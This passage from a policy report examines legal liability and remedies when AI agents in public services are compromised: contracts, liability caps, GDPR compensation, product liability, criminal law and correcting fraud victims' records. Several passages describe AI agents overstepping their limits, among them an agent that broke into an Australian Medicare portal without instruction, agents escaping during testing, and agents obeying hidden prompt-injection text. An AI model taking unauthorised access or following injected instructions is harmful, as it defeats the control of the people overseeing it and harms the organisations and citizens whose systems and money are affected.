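Scannell also doubts that the Commission's powers are strong enough, because he thinks they end with fines. Article 93 does let the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But as Scannell points out, a restriction might achieve little if people can still get the model online.

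### Voluntary commitments in the United States

No US federal law imposes duties like those of Article 55. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

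Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired the auditors. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have to begin with the company's own rules. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but a US agency could make part of the accord binding through a contract, for example by requiring a developer to hand over its auditor's findings about the model the agency rents.

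### What counts as appropriate security

Most of these laws require "appropriate" or proportionate security. Under Article 32 of the GDPR, what is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost of the measure, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. A duty to prevent every compromise would amount to a ban on using language models, because no known defence stops every prompt injection or finds every backdoor.

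In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data on more than six million people ended up online. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the break-in did not by itself prove that the agency's security had been inappropriate. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, and judges had to assess those measures, not just confirm that they existed. An agency that can't show what it considered and why is therefore in a weak position, even if its choices were sensible.

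Suppose the council could phone landlords on a known number before changing their bank details, at a cost of £30,000 a year, and that these calls would cut the annual chance of a fraud costing tenants and landlords £500,000 from 10% to 1%. The calls would prevent £45,000 of expected harm a year, so the council would find it hard to defend not making them. A second AI model that rereads every document might cost £200,000 a year and halve the remaining risk. That would prevent only another £2,500 of expected harm a year, so the council could reasonably refuse to buy it.

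In practice nobody knows these probabilities well, and a tenant who loses her home because the rent went astray has lost more than the rent. The estimate also goes out of date. If the council chose 10% when breaking into a network took a skilled team, it should revise that figure now that a model has done it in a test for $168.

Standards help by turning general wording into requirements that somebody can check. ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, grew out of a voluntary UK government code and sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. Under these principles, the people who build and run a system have to limit its permissions on other systems to what it needs, and those who run it have to log what it does. The rent agent that could change bank details without needing to would have failed the requirement on permissions, and nobody would have needed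 expertise in machine learning to notice.

NIST has instead adapted its general Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations already use. Its *Cyber AI Profile*, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adds guidance to the framework for when an organisation uses AI, defends itself with AI or faces attackers who have it. This suits an agency with an established security team that can extend its existing checks, but a small council may get more from ETSI's shorter list.

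Following either document is good evidence of appropriate security, but a court or regulator may still find the security inadequate. In the EU, only a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and the ETSI baseline isn't one. According to the European Parliament, the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give the presumption either.

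### What an agency can get from a contract

An agency can require the same protection in a contract before the law requires it. The EU has model clauses for public buyers of AI, last updated in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness and cyber security, into promises by the supplier to the buyer. A ministry that signs a contract with these clauses today can enforce those promises before the corresponding legal duties start, in December 2027 or later.

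The clauses leave the security measures blank, so the buyer has to know what to specify. If the contract promises only "appropriate security", the parties will argue about what that means after money has been lost. A warranty, which is a promise that something is true of the product, is more useful when it covers facts the council can check. The supplier could warrant, for example, that the agent's account cannot change bank details, or that every payment goes to an account the council has verified. No sensible supplier will warrant that its model can never be tricked, but the council could set a maximum success rate for attacks in an agreed injection test, as long as the test covers the whole product and someone updates the attacks.

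When a supplier handles personal data for an agency, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the supplier acts only on the agency's instructions, helps it meet its security duties and allows audits. But a right to audit once a year with a month's notice would not help a council that has just discovered a false payment. The council needs a separate right to the logs, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours for providing them, a list of what they contain and a period for which the supplier must keep them. If the supplier passes requests to a model developer that deletes them after a few days, the supplier has to store its own copy for the agreed period.

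The contract also needs to cover changes to the model. The agency could ask for 30 days' notice of a new version, to run its own test cases, and for access to the old version for a few months in case it has to reproduce a suspicious decision. Suppliers can fairly object that the developer may retire a version at short notice, and that some updates fix security flaws that shouldn't stay open for a month. Allowing urgent fixes with same-day notice would address the flaws, but a small supplier may have no control over when the developer retires a model.

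Under the GDPR, a supplier needs the agency's permission to pass personal data to a subcontractor, and it remains fully liable to the agency if the subcontractor fails to protect the data. This rule doesn't cover a free software package such as LiteLLM, whose maintainers may never see the agency's data or sign anything. The agency can close part of this gap by making the supplier responsible for every component it includes, whoever wrote it.

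An indemnity goes further than a warranty. The supplier promises to cover particular losses, such as the cost of notifying everyone whose data leaked. Depending on the wording, the agency may not have to prove that the supplier did anything wrong, only that the event happened and what it cost. This helps after a prompt injection, when the supplier could plausibly argue that its defences were as good as anyone's. But an indemnity transfers only the cost. The agency still has its duties under Article 32, and it can't tell a tenant to take her complaint to a subcontractor.

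### How a liability cap leaves the loss with taxpayers

The EU's model clauses don't cover liability, so the agency has to settle that elsewhere in the contract. Suppliers nearly always ask for a cap on their liability. The UK's central purchasing body, the Crown Commercial Service, wrote standard Core Terms that limit liability in each contract year to the greater of £5 million and 150% of the estimated yearly charges, unless the buyer's order specifies otherwise. Some losses have separate limits, including those from breaches of data protection law.

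Suppose a tax authority pays £2 million a year for an AI agent under these terms. The cap is £5 million, because 150% of the charges would be only £3 million. An intruder hijacks the agent and issues £12 million in false refunds. Investigation, repairs and temporary staff cost another £4 million, and the authority gets £1 million back from the recipients, which leaves a loss of £15 million. If the supplier was at fault and all of the loss counts under the contract, the result depends on the cap:

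| Limit on what the supplier pays | Supplier pays | Taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|
| One year's charges | £2 million | £13 million |
| UK standard terms | £5 million | £10 million |
| A negotiated cap of £10 million | £10 million | £5 million |
| No cap, but the supplier has only £6 million in assets and insurance | £6 million | £9 million |

A high cap can be worth less than it seems, as the last row shows. If thirty authorities used this supplier and all suffered the same attack, they would share the £6 million and get £200,000 each. An authority should ask for proof of insurance and check whether the policy excludes AI and whether a single limit applies to all the insurer's payments for the year.

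The model developer may pay even less. If the supplier rents the model for £300,000 a year and the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, the supplier can recover at most £300,000 from the developer, even if the model was the cause. The supplier would bear the other £4.7 million of its payment under the standard terms, so it has good reason to resist a higher cap on its own liability.

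A higher cap also costs money. If there is a 2% chance of this attack each year, raising the cap from £5 million to £15 million moves an expected loss of £200,000 a year from the authority to the supplier. The supplier would probably raise its price by at least that much, which is a tenth of the whole contract. A large authority might reasonably decide to keep the risk, since it can absorb one bad year more easily than a small company can. It should make that decision openly and set money aside, because otherwise it takes on the risk by signing the contract, without anyone telling parliament.

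A daily ceiling on refunds, like the one suggested for the Irish tax scenario, may be better value for the authority. With a ceiling of £100,000 a day, an intruder who went unnoticed for 20 days could take at most £2 million, instead of £12 million. The ceiling limits the loss even if the supplier is bankrupt, and the authority doesn't have to prove a breach of contract.

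## Who pays for the harm

A liability cap in a tax authority's contract with its supplier divides a loss between the two. When an intruder copies a taxpayer's file, the taxpayer is not a party to that contract, so she gets compensation only if the law gives her a claim of her own.

### What a claimant has to prove

In England, Ireland, Australia and other common-law countries, the general claim for harm caused by carelessness is negligence. To win any compensation, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than was reasonable, that she suffered a kind of loss the law recognises, and that the carelessness caused that loss.

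A tenant whose rent went to an attacker because the council's AI agent obeyed hidden text can probably prove carelessness, since the agent's account had permission to change bank details and didn't need it. It is harder to prove that the council owed her a duty of care, because English courts are reluctant to find one where parliament has created a benefit with its own appeals. In 2007 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a mother and her children that the Child Support Agency had carelessly failed to assess and collect maintenance, partly because the legislation already gave her other remedies. A council could make the same argument about help with rent.

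Her claim is also difficult because her loss is purely financial. Negligence law mainly covers injury and damaged property. Lawyers call financial loss without either of these "pure economic loss", and a claimant can usually recover it only from someone who took on responsibility for her finances, as an adviser does. By contrast, French law in principle compensates any loss caused by someone's fault. The main German rule protects health, property and similar rights but not money as such, so a claim against the same careless supplier could fail in Germany even if it would succeed in France.

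### A thief between the two

The council will also point out that a criminal took the money. Generally, people don't have to protect others from strangers' crimes, and a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the loss. But a defendant whose job was to guard against that crime can't rely on either rule.

In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the householder had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The decorator had to pay because he had neglected a precaution whose purpose was to keep thieves out.

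A body that has control over a wrongdoer can also be liable for the harm the wrongdoer causes. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for a yacht that young offenders had damaged after escaping while their officers slept. Without such control, the mere possibility of crime is not enough to make someone liable. In a case decided in 1987, vandals had set fire to a company's empty cinema, and the fire had damaged neighbouring buildings. The same court rejected the claim against the company because the company did not know that anyone had been breaking in.

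These cases suggest that liability for a prompt injection would depend partly on what the council knew about the risk. A council that knew its agent followed hidden instructions, and left it in charge of payments, would be in a similar position to the decorator. A council that had never heard of the problem could once have compared itself to the cinema's owner, but it is now hard to believe that any organisation buying AI agents hasn't heard of it. The tenant must still show that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. If the attacker had also taken over the landlord's phone, calling the landlord to check the new bank details would have made no difference.

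Courts disagree about whether negligence law covers stolen data. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed a claim against UPMC, a hospital group, after thieves stole the records of about 62,000 current and former employees and used some of them to file false tax returns. The court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care of it, and that the thieves' crime did not remove this duty. In 2021 the High Court in London dismissed a negligence claim against an electronics retailer that hackers had attacked, because data protection law already set the retailer's duties.

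### The Bulgarian tax agency case

Data protection law gives victims of a breach a more direct claim. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers damage from an infringement to compensation from the controller or processor. The leading judgment on such compensation after a hack is *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), which arose from the 2019 hack of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency.

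Several hundred people sued the agency. One woman, whom the judgment calls VB, asked for 1,000 leva, or about €510. Nobody had yet misused her data, but she feared that somebody would, or that criminals might blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim in November 2020. It reasoned that outsiders had carried out the attack, that she had not proved any failure by the agency, and that she had suffered no damage. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

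The court refused to treat the break-in as proof of inadequate security, which favoured the agency. The court reasoned that the GDPR requires organisations to manage risks, not eliminate them, and that a duty to demonstrate appropriate measures would make no sense if every breach automatically counted against the agency.

VB did better on the other points. The court required the agency to prove that its security was adequate, because the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that it wasn't. An expert's report may help the judge assess the security measures, but national rules can't require one in every case or treat it as conclusive.

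An agency can't escape liability merely because the hackers were outsiders. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, which it can do by showing that its failing did not cause the loss. Suppose an agency leaves its backup tapes unencrypted, but the intruder copies the live database using a password whose theft proper precautions could not have prevented. Leaving the tapes unencrypted was a breach of duty, but it did not cause this loss. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023) summarises the similar approach of the court's adviser as liability for presumed fault, which is stricter than negligence because the victim doesn't have to identify the mistake.

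Fear of misuse can count as damage, however minor, but the claimant must prove that she suffered it, and the national court must check that the fear is well founded in her circumstances. Fear of identity theft is easy to justify when an agency's tax records are on the internet. Fear of kidnapping probably needs more, such as evidence that the files revealed an unusually wealthy person's address. In January 2024 the court held that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough, in the case of a customer whose papers a shop had given to someone else for about half an hour.

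National courts decide how much compensation people receive for fearing that their data will be misused. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook. In August 2025, the Court of Appeal in London also accepted that a well-founded fear could justify compensation under the UK GDPR, in a case about police officers' pension statements sent to out-of-date addresses.

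Even at €510 each, compensating all six million people in the Bulgarian breach would cost about €3.1 billion, in a country that then had about seven million inhabitants. The victims would pay most of this themselves through their taxes. Compensation from a public body is therefore more useful for moving money to the people who were hurt worst than for paying everybody, though the prospect of a large bill also gives the agency a reason to spend more on security.

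Compensation may reach only a small share of the people whose data is exposed. In 2014, Australia's immigration department accidentally published details of more than 9,000 people in detention. In 2021, the country's privacy regulator ordered compensation, mostly between A$500 and A$20,000 each, but only for the 1,297 people who had sent in evidence of their loss.

### Suing the government in the United States

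In the US, nobody can sue the government without its consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims over carelessness by federal employees. One exception, the discretionary-function exception, bars claims over decisions that leave room for judgement and involve public policy considerations, even if the official decided badly.

Suppose a US agency decides to hire more fraud investigators instead of adding a second approval for refunds. That is a choice about how to spend public money, so the discretionary function exception would probably block a claim by someone harmed because the second approval was missing. If a binding federal rule required the second approval and a manager forgot to switch it on, the exception would not apply, because the manager had no choice to make. This gives agencies a reason to keep their security rules vague, since precise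 rules make it easier to sue when staff break them. Another exception covers claims about the assessment or collection of taxes, so a taxpayer harmed by a hijacked refund agent might lose without a judge considering the agency's security.

People whose data a federal agency has lost therefore often turn to the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets them sue the government on narrower terms. The agency must have broken the act intentionally or wilfully, and the claimant must have suffered actual damages. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that actual damages means financial loss, so distress does not count. VB's claim in Bulgaria would have failed under the act unless she could show that the agency had acted wilfully and had cost her money.

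The largest test of these rules followed a data theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the US federal workforce. In 2015, OPM disclosed the theft of background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The records included Social Security numbers and millions of fingerprints. Some victims alleged that thieves had since filed false tax returns in their names.

A federal judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2017. Two years later, an appeals court revived the main Privacy Act claims. It accepted that victims could sue over a substantial risk of identity theft, and that OPM's alleged failure to act on years of warnings from its inspector general could be wilful misconduct. The contractor KeyPoint, whose stolen login details the hackers had used, could not claim the government's immunity, because the victims alleged that it had broken the security standards it was supposed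 to follow.

OPM and KeyPoint's successor settled in 2022 for $63 million, of which the government paid $60 million. The total came to about $3 for each person whose records the hackers took. But only people who had lost money or spent time dealing with the breach could claim, and each received at least $700, so the fund could pay at most 90,000 people, about 0.4% of those affected. The inspector's warnings were decisive in this case, because an agency with equally poor security but no such warnings would have been much harder to sue.

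### Software as a defective product

A victim who can't sue the agency may be able to sue the company that made the software. From 9 December 2026, the new EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as the manufacturer. The company is liable if a defect injures someone, even if the company was not at fault, and no contract term can remove the victim's right to hold it liable.

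A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court judging this must consider any security requirements that affect safety. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after they released the product, but they lose this defence if the cause is a missing security update that was within their control.

For example, a manufacturer leaves a known flaw unpatched in the booking assistant it sells to a public health service. An intruder uses the flaw to cancel appointments, and a patient whose treatment is delayed suffers harm worth €200,000. The manufacturer can't pay only €100,000 by arguing that the intruder was half to blame, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's contribution. It has to pay the full sum and can then try to recover some of it from the intruder. The rule matches the reasoning in the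 decorator's case, but the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, which is difficult without seeing the code. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. That presumption will become more useful in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements start to apply. If the case is so technical that proof would still be excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

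The directive's main weakness for public services is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction of data that isn't used for work. Lost money counts only if it follows from one of these, such as a patient's lost wages while she recovers from an injury. ActuIA points out that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses themselves. The directive would not help those customers, or a claimant whose benefit went to a thief. A ministry that paid false refunds could not claim either, because only individuals can. A leak of private information qualifies only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

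The directive also leaves out software that volunteers develop and share outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such code into a product is responsible for that product. A ministry that develops an agent for its own use could count as a manufacturer. But the directive covers such an agent only if it is first used in the course of a commercial activity, and collecting taxes probably isn't one.

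These rights also depend on national law. Each member state has to pass legislation by 9 December, and Germany's cabinet, for example, approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive against a private manufacturer. She would have to use the old national rules or sue the state for failing to pass the new ones on time. Products on the market before that date stay under the old rules, so victims of defects in older software may not benefit for years. The UK isn't bound by the directive, and its Consumer Protection Act of 1987 follows the EU's earlier rules, under which it is unclear whether software alone is a product.

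### The dispute over AI liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have applied to fault-based claims for any loss that national law recognises, so it could have helped with some of the financial losses that product liability leaves out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the loss.

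The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate that October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said everyone would expect the maker of an exploding phone charger to pay, and compared AI companies to that maker. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, the stage at which the agents got out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

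Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the European Parliament's work on the law that postponed parts of the AI Act, thinks the act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, repeatedly made the same argument at a summit in Dublin. The dispute doesn't follow party lines completely. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a centre-right member from Germany, was among those who saw gaps in the legislation.

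The AI Act doesn't compensate victims. If the Commission fines a developer 3% of its turnover, a hospital that spent €500,000 cleaning up after the developer's agent receives none of the fine. It would have to sue under national law, and countries differ on whether victims can recover such a loss. Opponents of a new law reasonably point out that the Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody knows how much harm they will prevent, and that a supplier facing another set of claims will charge public buyers more. A narrow law could still compensate victims by making developers pay for the clean-up after their agents break into other people's systems, without changing the rules for every chatbot.

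### When nobody told the agent to break in

A break-in such as the one at Australia's Medicare statistics portal raises a different problem in criminal law. OpenAI had asked its agent for figures on medicine spending, and the agent broke in on its own. Australian law makes it an offence to access restricted data or modify data without authorisation, but the prosecution must prove that a person intended the access or modification. Sparke Helmore considers this difficult to prove when a model acts outside its instructions.

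The agent can't be the defendant. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie points out that an agent has no legal personality, so it can't legally hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor has to show that the company or one of its staff had them. One possible route is Australia's Criminal Code, which lets a court attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Proving that OpenAI's culture tolerated hacking would be much harder than proving that its test environment was badly secured.

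The basic British offence requires a person to intend to access a computer and to know that the access is unauthorised. The main American law also requires intentional access. An engineer who starts an agent on a research task and leaves it unattended meets neither requirement. That could change if a company repeats a test after seeing its agent break into outside systems. An engineer who knows that the agent will almost certainly do it again is close to intending it, though knowing only that it might is usually not enough for these offences.

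Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, had argued that OpenAI should be prosecuted because it could easily have prevented the intrusion, for example by disconnecting the test computer from the internet. Walsh also told the Guardian that AI companies are almost too rich to be deterred by fines.

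The official review by PM&C called for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It recommended that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This avoids the problem of proving intent, because the court would examine the company's precautions instead. Australia and the UK already use such an offence against companies whose staff or agents pay foreign bribes.

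Deciding which steps were reasonable will be hard. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University warns that prosecutors would have trouble proving fault and that the harm was foreseeable. A developer could more plausibly claim surprise before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be more useful, as in workplace safety, where an employer who acts unreasonably pays a penalty and only a reckless one faces criminal charges. Civil penalties seem more practical for most break-ins because a regulator could act without proving a crime. But a penalty normally goes to the government's general budget, so Services Australia would normally need a separate claim or a compensation order to recover its costs.

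Who acted can be easier to settle in civil law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about discounted fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, an agent that breaks into a portal is the developer's tool, so the developer can't blame a third party's crime. At most, the developer could argue that the agent's actions were unforeseeable. The case then resembles that of the escaped young offenders, except that the developer has nobody else to blame.

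In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), Daniel Stone asks what OpenAI owed the Australian officials who had to investigate. Their working hours cost money, but if the agent damaged nothing, a court might treat those hours as pure economic loss, which is harder to recover. OpenAI could also argue that the portal's own security flaw should reduce any award. Australians whose health statistics were in the portal have no obvious claim, because the figures were aggregated. If an agent did take someone's medical records, the victim would have to prove under Australia's new privacy tort that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. Sparke Helmore expects that many individuals will be unable to get the necessary evidence, although a court can order a company to hand over documents once a case has begun.

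### The refund scenario, loss by loss

The Irish tax scenario, in which an intruder gets in through the coordinating platform, shows how these rules combine. Suppose, as in the liability cap example, that the authority is €15 million short after recoveries and the supplier, which was at fault, has to pay only €5 million.

Suppose also that the intruder copied the files of 100,000 people. Identity thieves take an average of €800 each from 1,000 of them. The other 99,000 have a well-founded fear of identity theft, and a court would value that fear at €100 per person. The table assumes that the authority can't prove its security was appropriate, that all 1,000 people who lost money claim successfully, and that 5,000 of the others do.

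| Loss | Total | Who pays | Left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds and repairs, after recoveries | €15 million | Supplier, €5 million | €10 million, with the treasury |
| Money taken by identity thieves | €800,000 | Tax authority | Nothing |
| Fear of misuse | €9.9 million | Tax authority, €500,000 | €9.4 million, with 94,000 people who didn't claim |

If the authority can prove that its security was appropriate, it owes the taxpayers nothing. Even if it can't, each of the 1,000 people has to show that this breach led to the theft of her €800, which is difficult if her details had also leaked from a shop. She could sue the supplier instead, but it would be liable under Article 82 only if it had broken the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the authority's instructions. If both were responsible, a court can make either one pay her in full, and they can divide the cost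 between them afterwards.

The treasury has few other ways to recover its missing €10 million. If the supplier bought the platform from another company, the treasury has no contract with that company, and a negligence claim would face the rule that limits claims for pure economic loss. The model developer probably owes nothing, because the model didn't cause the loss. If the intruder had hijacked the agents with a prompt injection, the authority would still have to show that the developer owed it a duty and could reasonably have prevented the attack, and no developer can yet prevent every such attack.

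Product liability helps only a few people. A taxpayer who becomes clinically depressed after losing her savings could claim against the platform's manufacturer if she can link her illness to a security defect. The intruder's role in the harm wouldn't reduce the amount the manufacturer owes her. A neighbour who lost the same sum but stayed well would get nothing under product liability.

Other losses may never lead to a lawsuit. When the authority switches off the agents, an honest taxpayer may wait two months for a €3,000 refund and pay €90 in overdraft charges. Tax law may entitle her to interest, but at 4% a year she would receive €20, leaving her €70 out of pocket. An hour with a solicitor would cost more than that.

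The thief is liable for all of these losses, but he may be abroad or have spent the money. If police arrest him two years later with €1.5 million left, the treasury and the taxpayers will compete for less than a tenth of the combined total of what he took and the damage he caused. EU law requires member states to have compensation schemes for victims of violent crime, but this requirement doesn't cover people whose tax files were copied.

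A government could set up its own scheme to pay every affected person a fixed sum without requiring proof of fault or fear. At €100 each, this would cost €10 million, as much as the treasury lost on the refunds. Paying only proven losses, such as the €800 and the overdraft charges, would cost less, and people would not need a lawyer to claim them.

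## Correcting decisions and clearing the people harmed

Compensation doesn't cancel a debt or take someone's name off a list of suspected fraudsters. Suppose a thief passes an identity check as a woman called Anna and claims €6,000 in housing support, which the agency pays into his account over six months. The agency sends its letters to an address the thief gave. A year later it discovers that Anna had a full-time job all along. It sends her a demand for €6,000, flags her for suspected fraud and shares the flag with the tax authority and her council, which stops her childcare support. Anna first hears of all this when the demand arrives.

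Her records at the agency look just like those of a claimant who lied about her job. Whether she can clear her name depends largely on who has to prove what.

### Suspending, reopening and correcting

The agency should first suspend collection of the disputed debt. Taking €150 a month from Anna's wages during an eight-month investigation would leave her without €1,200 that she might need for rent. Waiting costs the agency much less, since it can still collect the money if she turns out to owe it. Some people will dispute genuine debts to gain time, so the suspension needs a review date. The council should also resume the childcare payments if it stopped them only because of the flag.

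Next, the agency has to reopen its decisions. If it cancels only the debt, its records will still show that Anna received €6,000, which could count against her in a later claim. It also needs to record that she never made the original claim. Time limits can make it hard to reopen a decision, because they often run from the decision letter, which went to the thief.

The agency then has to correct the copies. Under the GDPR, Anna can ask it to restrict the use of disputed data while it checks them. If the data are wrong, it must tell every recipient about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But correcting the flag doesn't reopen the council's decision to stop her childcare support. The agency should therefore ask each recipient what it did because of the flag, and each recipient should ask the same of anyone it passed the flag to.

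This problem arose on a large scale in the US after thieves claimed pandemic unemployment benefits in other people's names. Victims received tax forms showing income they had never received. The federal tax authority told them to ask their state for a corrected form and, if it didn't arrive in time, to declare only the income they had received. This let victims file an accurate return without waiting for the state to correct its mistake.

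### Why nobody can reissue a face

The last step is to give Anna new credentials. The agency can cancel a password, close the hijacked account and issue a digital credential with a new secret key, but it can't give her a new face or voice. Some systems store a face as a scrambled set of numbers and can replace a leaked set with one scrambled differently. This stops a thief from reusing the leaked numbers, but not one who made a false video from photographs, because he still has the photographs.

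The agency therefore has to stop accepting Anna's face as sufficient proof. It could require a cryptographic credential or an office visit before anyone opens a claim in her name or changes her bank details. Other services that use the same sign-in need to do this too. Anna may have to travel to an office because somebody else committed a crime, so she should have a say in which extra check applies. The note on her account must make clear that she is a victim, or the next official may mistake it for another fraud flag.

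### What Anna can prove

Most of the evidence about the false claim is out of Anna's reach:

| Question | What Anna may have | What the agency or its supplier may have |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the phone? | Proof of where she was that day | The device, its network address and other claims made from it |
| Was a live face in front of the camera? | Nothing | The liveness result and any sign of a virtual camera |
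| Who received the money? | Her own bank statements | The account number and, through the bank, the holder's name |
| Did anyone alter the record later? | Nothing | The audit trail |

The overall accuracy of an agency's identity check can be very weak evidence against someone who denies making a claim, though the agency might cite it. In the earlier example of a national service, 9.5 million genuine users passed the check and impostors got into 2,000 accounts, so 99.98% of the people it accepted were genuine. But most of those 9.5 million never dispute anything. If all 2,000 victims deny making a claim, along with 1,000 real claimants who want to escape a debt, two thirds of the people denying a claim are telling the truth.

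Varela and Rocha (2026), in *Fraudes na abertura de contas digitais e assinatura biométrica facial*, describe three Brazilian appeal rulings in disputes between banks and customers who denied signing a contract. All three courts refused to accept an isolated selfie as proof of consent. The São Paulo court held that a selfie did not even show that the bank had used facial biometrics. The location recorded in the documents also differed significantly from the customer's address. In Rio de Janeiro, the bank had only a selfie and no adequate certification of the electronic signature, and the court found that outsiders could easily manipulate such a contract. The Pernambuco court found no technical evidence linking the photo to the customer's consent to a loan. It held that once a customer disputes a contract, the bank must prove it was properly made.

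Varela and Rocha argue that the burden of proof belongs with the bank because it designed the check and holds the records. Otherwise the victim would have to audit a system she has never had access to. They would expect the bank to produce evidence such as access logs, the device used, the face-match score, evidence that a live person was present, and proof that nobody has altered the file.

These rulings concern banks, which Brazilian law holds liable, even when they are not at fault, for frauds that are an ordinary risk of banking. A benefits claimant can't assume the same rules protect her. Varela and Rocha chose the rulings to illustrate their argument, so the rulings don't show how often banks lose.

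The reasoning still applies well to Anna, because the agency also designed the check and controls the evidence. Once she specifically denies making the claim, a fair rule would require the agency to produce the logs and trace the payment, and to cancel the debt if it can't. Good logs wouldn't always be enough to uphold the debt, because when a forged video fools a liveness check, the log records a live face. The fraudsters whom Brazilian police pursued in Operation Face Off reportedly targeted this kind of check.

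The main objection is that dishonest claimants would deny their claims too. If all 1,000 in the example escaped a €6,000 debt, the agency would lose €6 million. Tracing the payments should catch most of them, since people who did make a claim usually have the money paid into their own account.

### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

If the agency prosecuted Anna in England, the court would presume that its computer was working properly until someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this rule, which judges developed. The prosecution would still have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but it wouldn't have to begin by showing that the software worked.

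The law on computer evidence used to be stricter. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti described section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 as requiring anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation. The condition about improper use would be especially valuable after a compromise, because the prosecutor would have to look for signs of an intruder.

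The presumption became notorious because of Horizon, accounting software that the Post Office used in its branches. Faults in Horizon created apparent shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and the software's supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. The subpostmasters also lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to find the faults (Solicitors Journal, *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*).

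It is hard to tell how many convictions the legal presumption that computers are reliable caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Seema Misra, who was jailed in 2010 while pregnant, had challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly and disclose what it knew. Abolishing the presumption would therefore help most if prosecutors also had to hand over the records.

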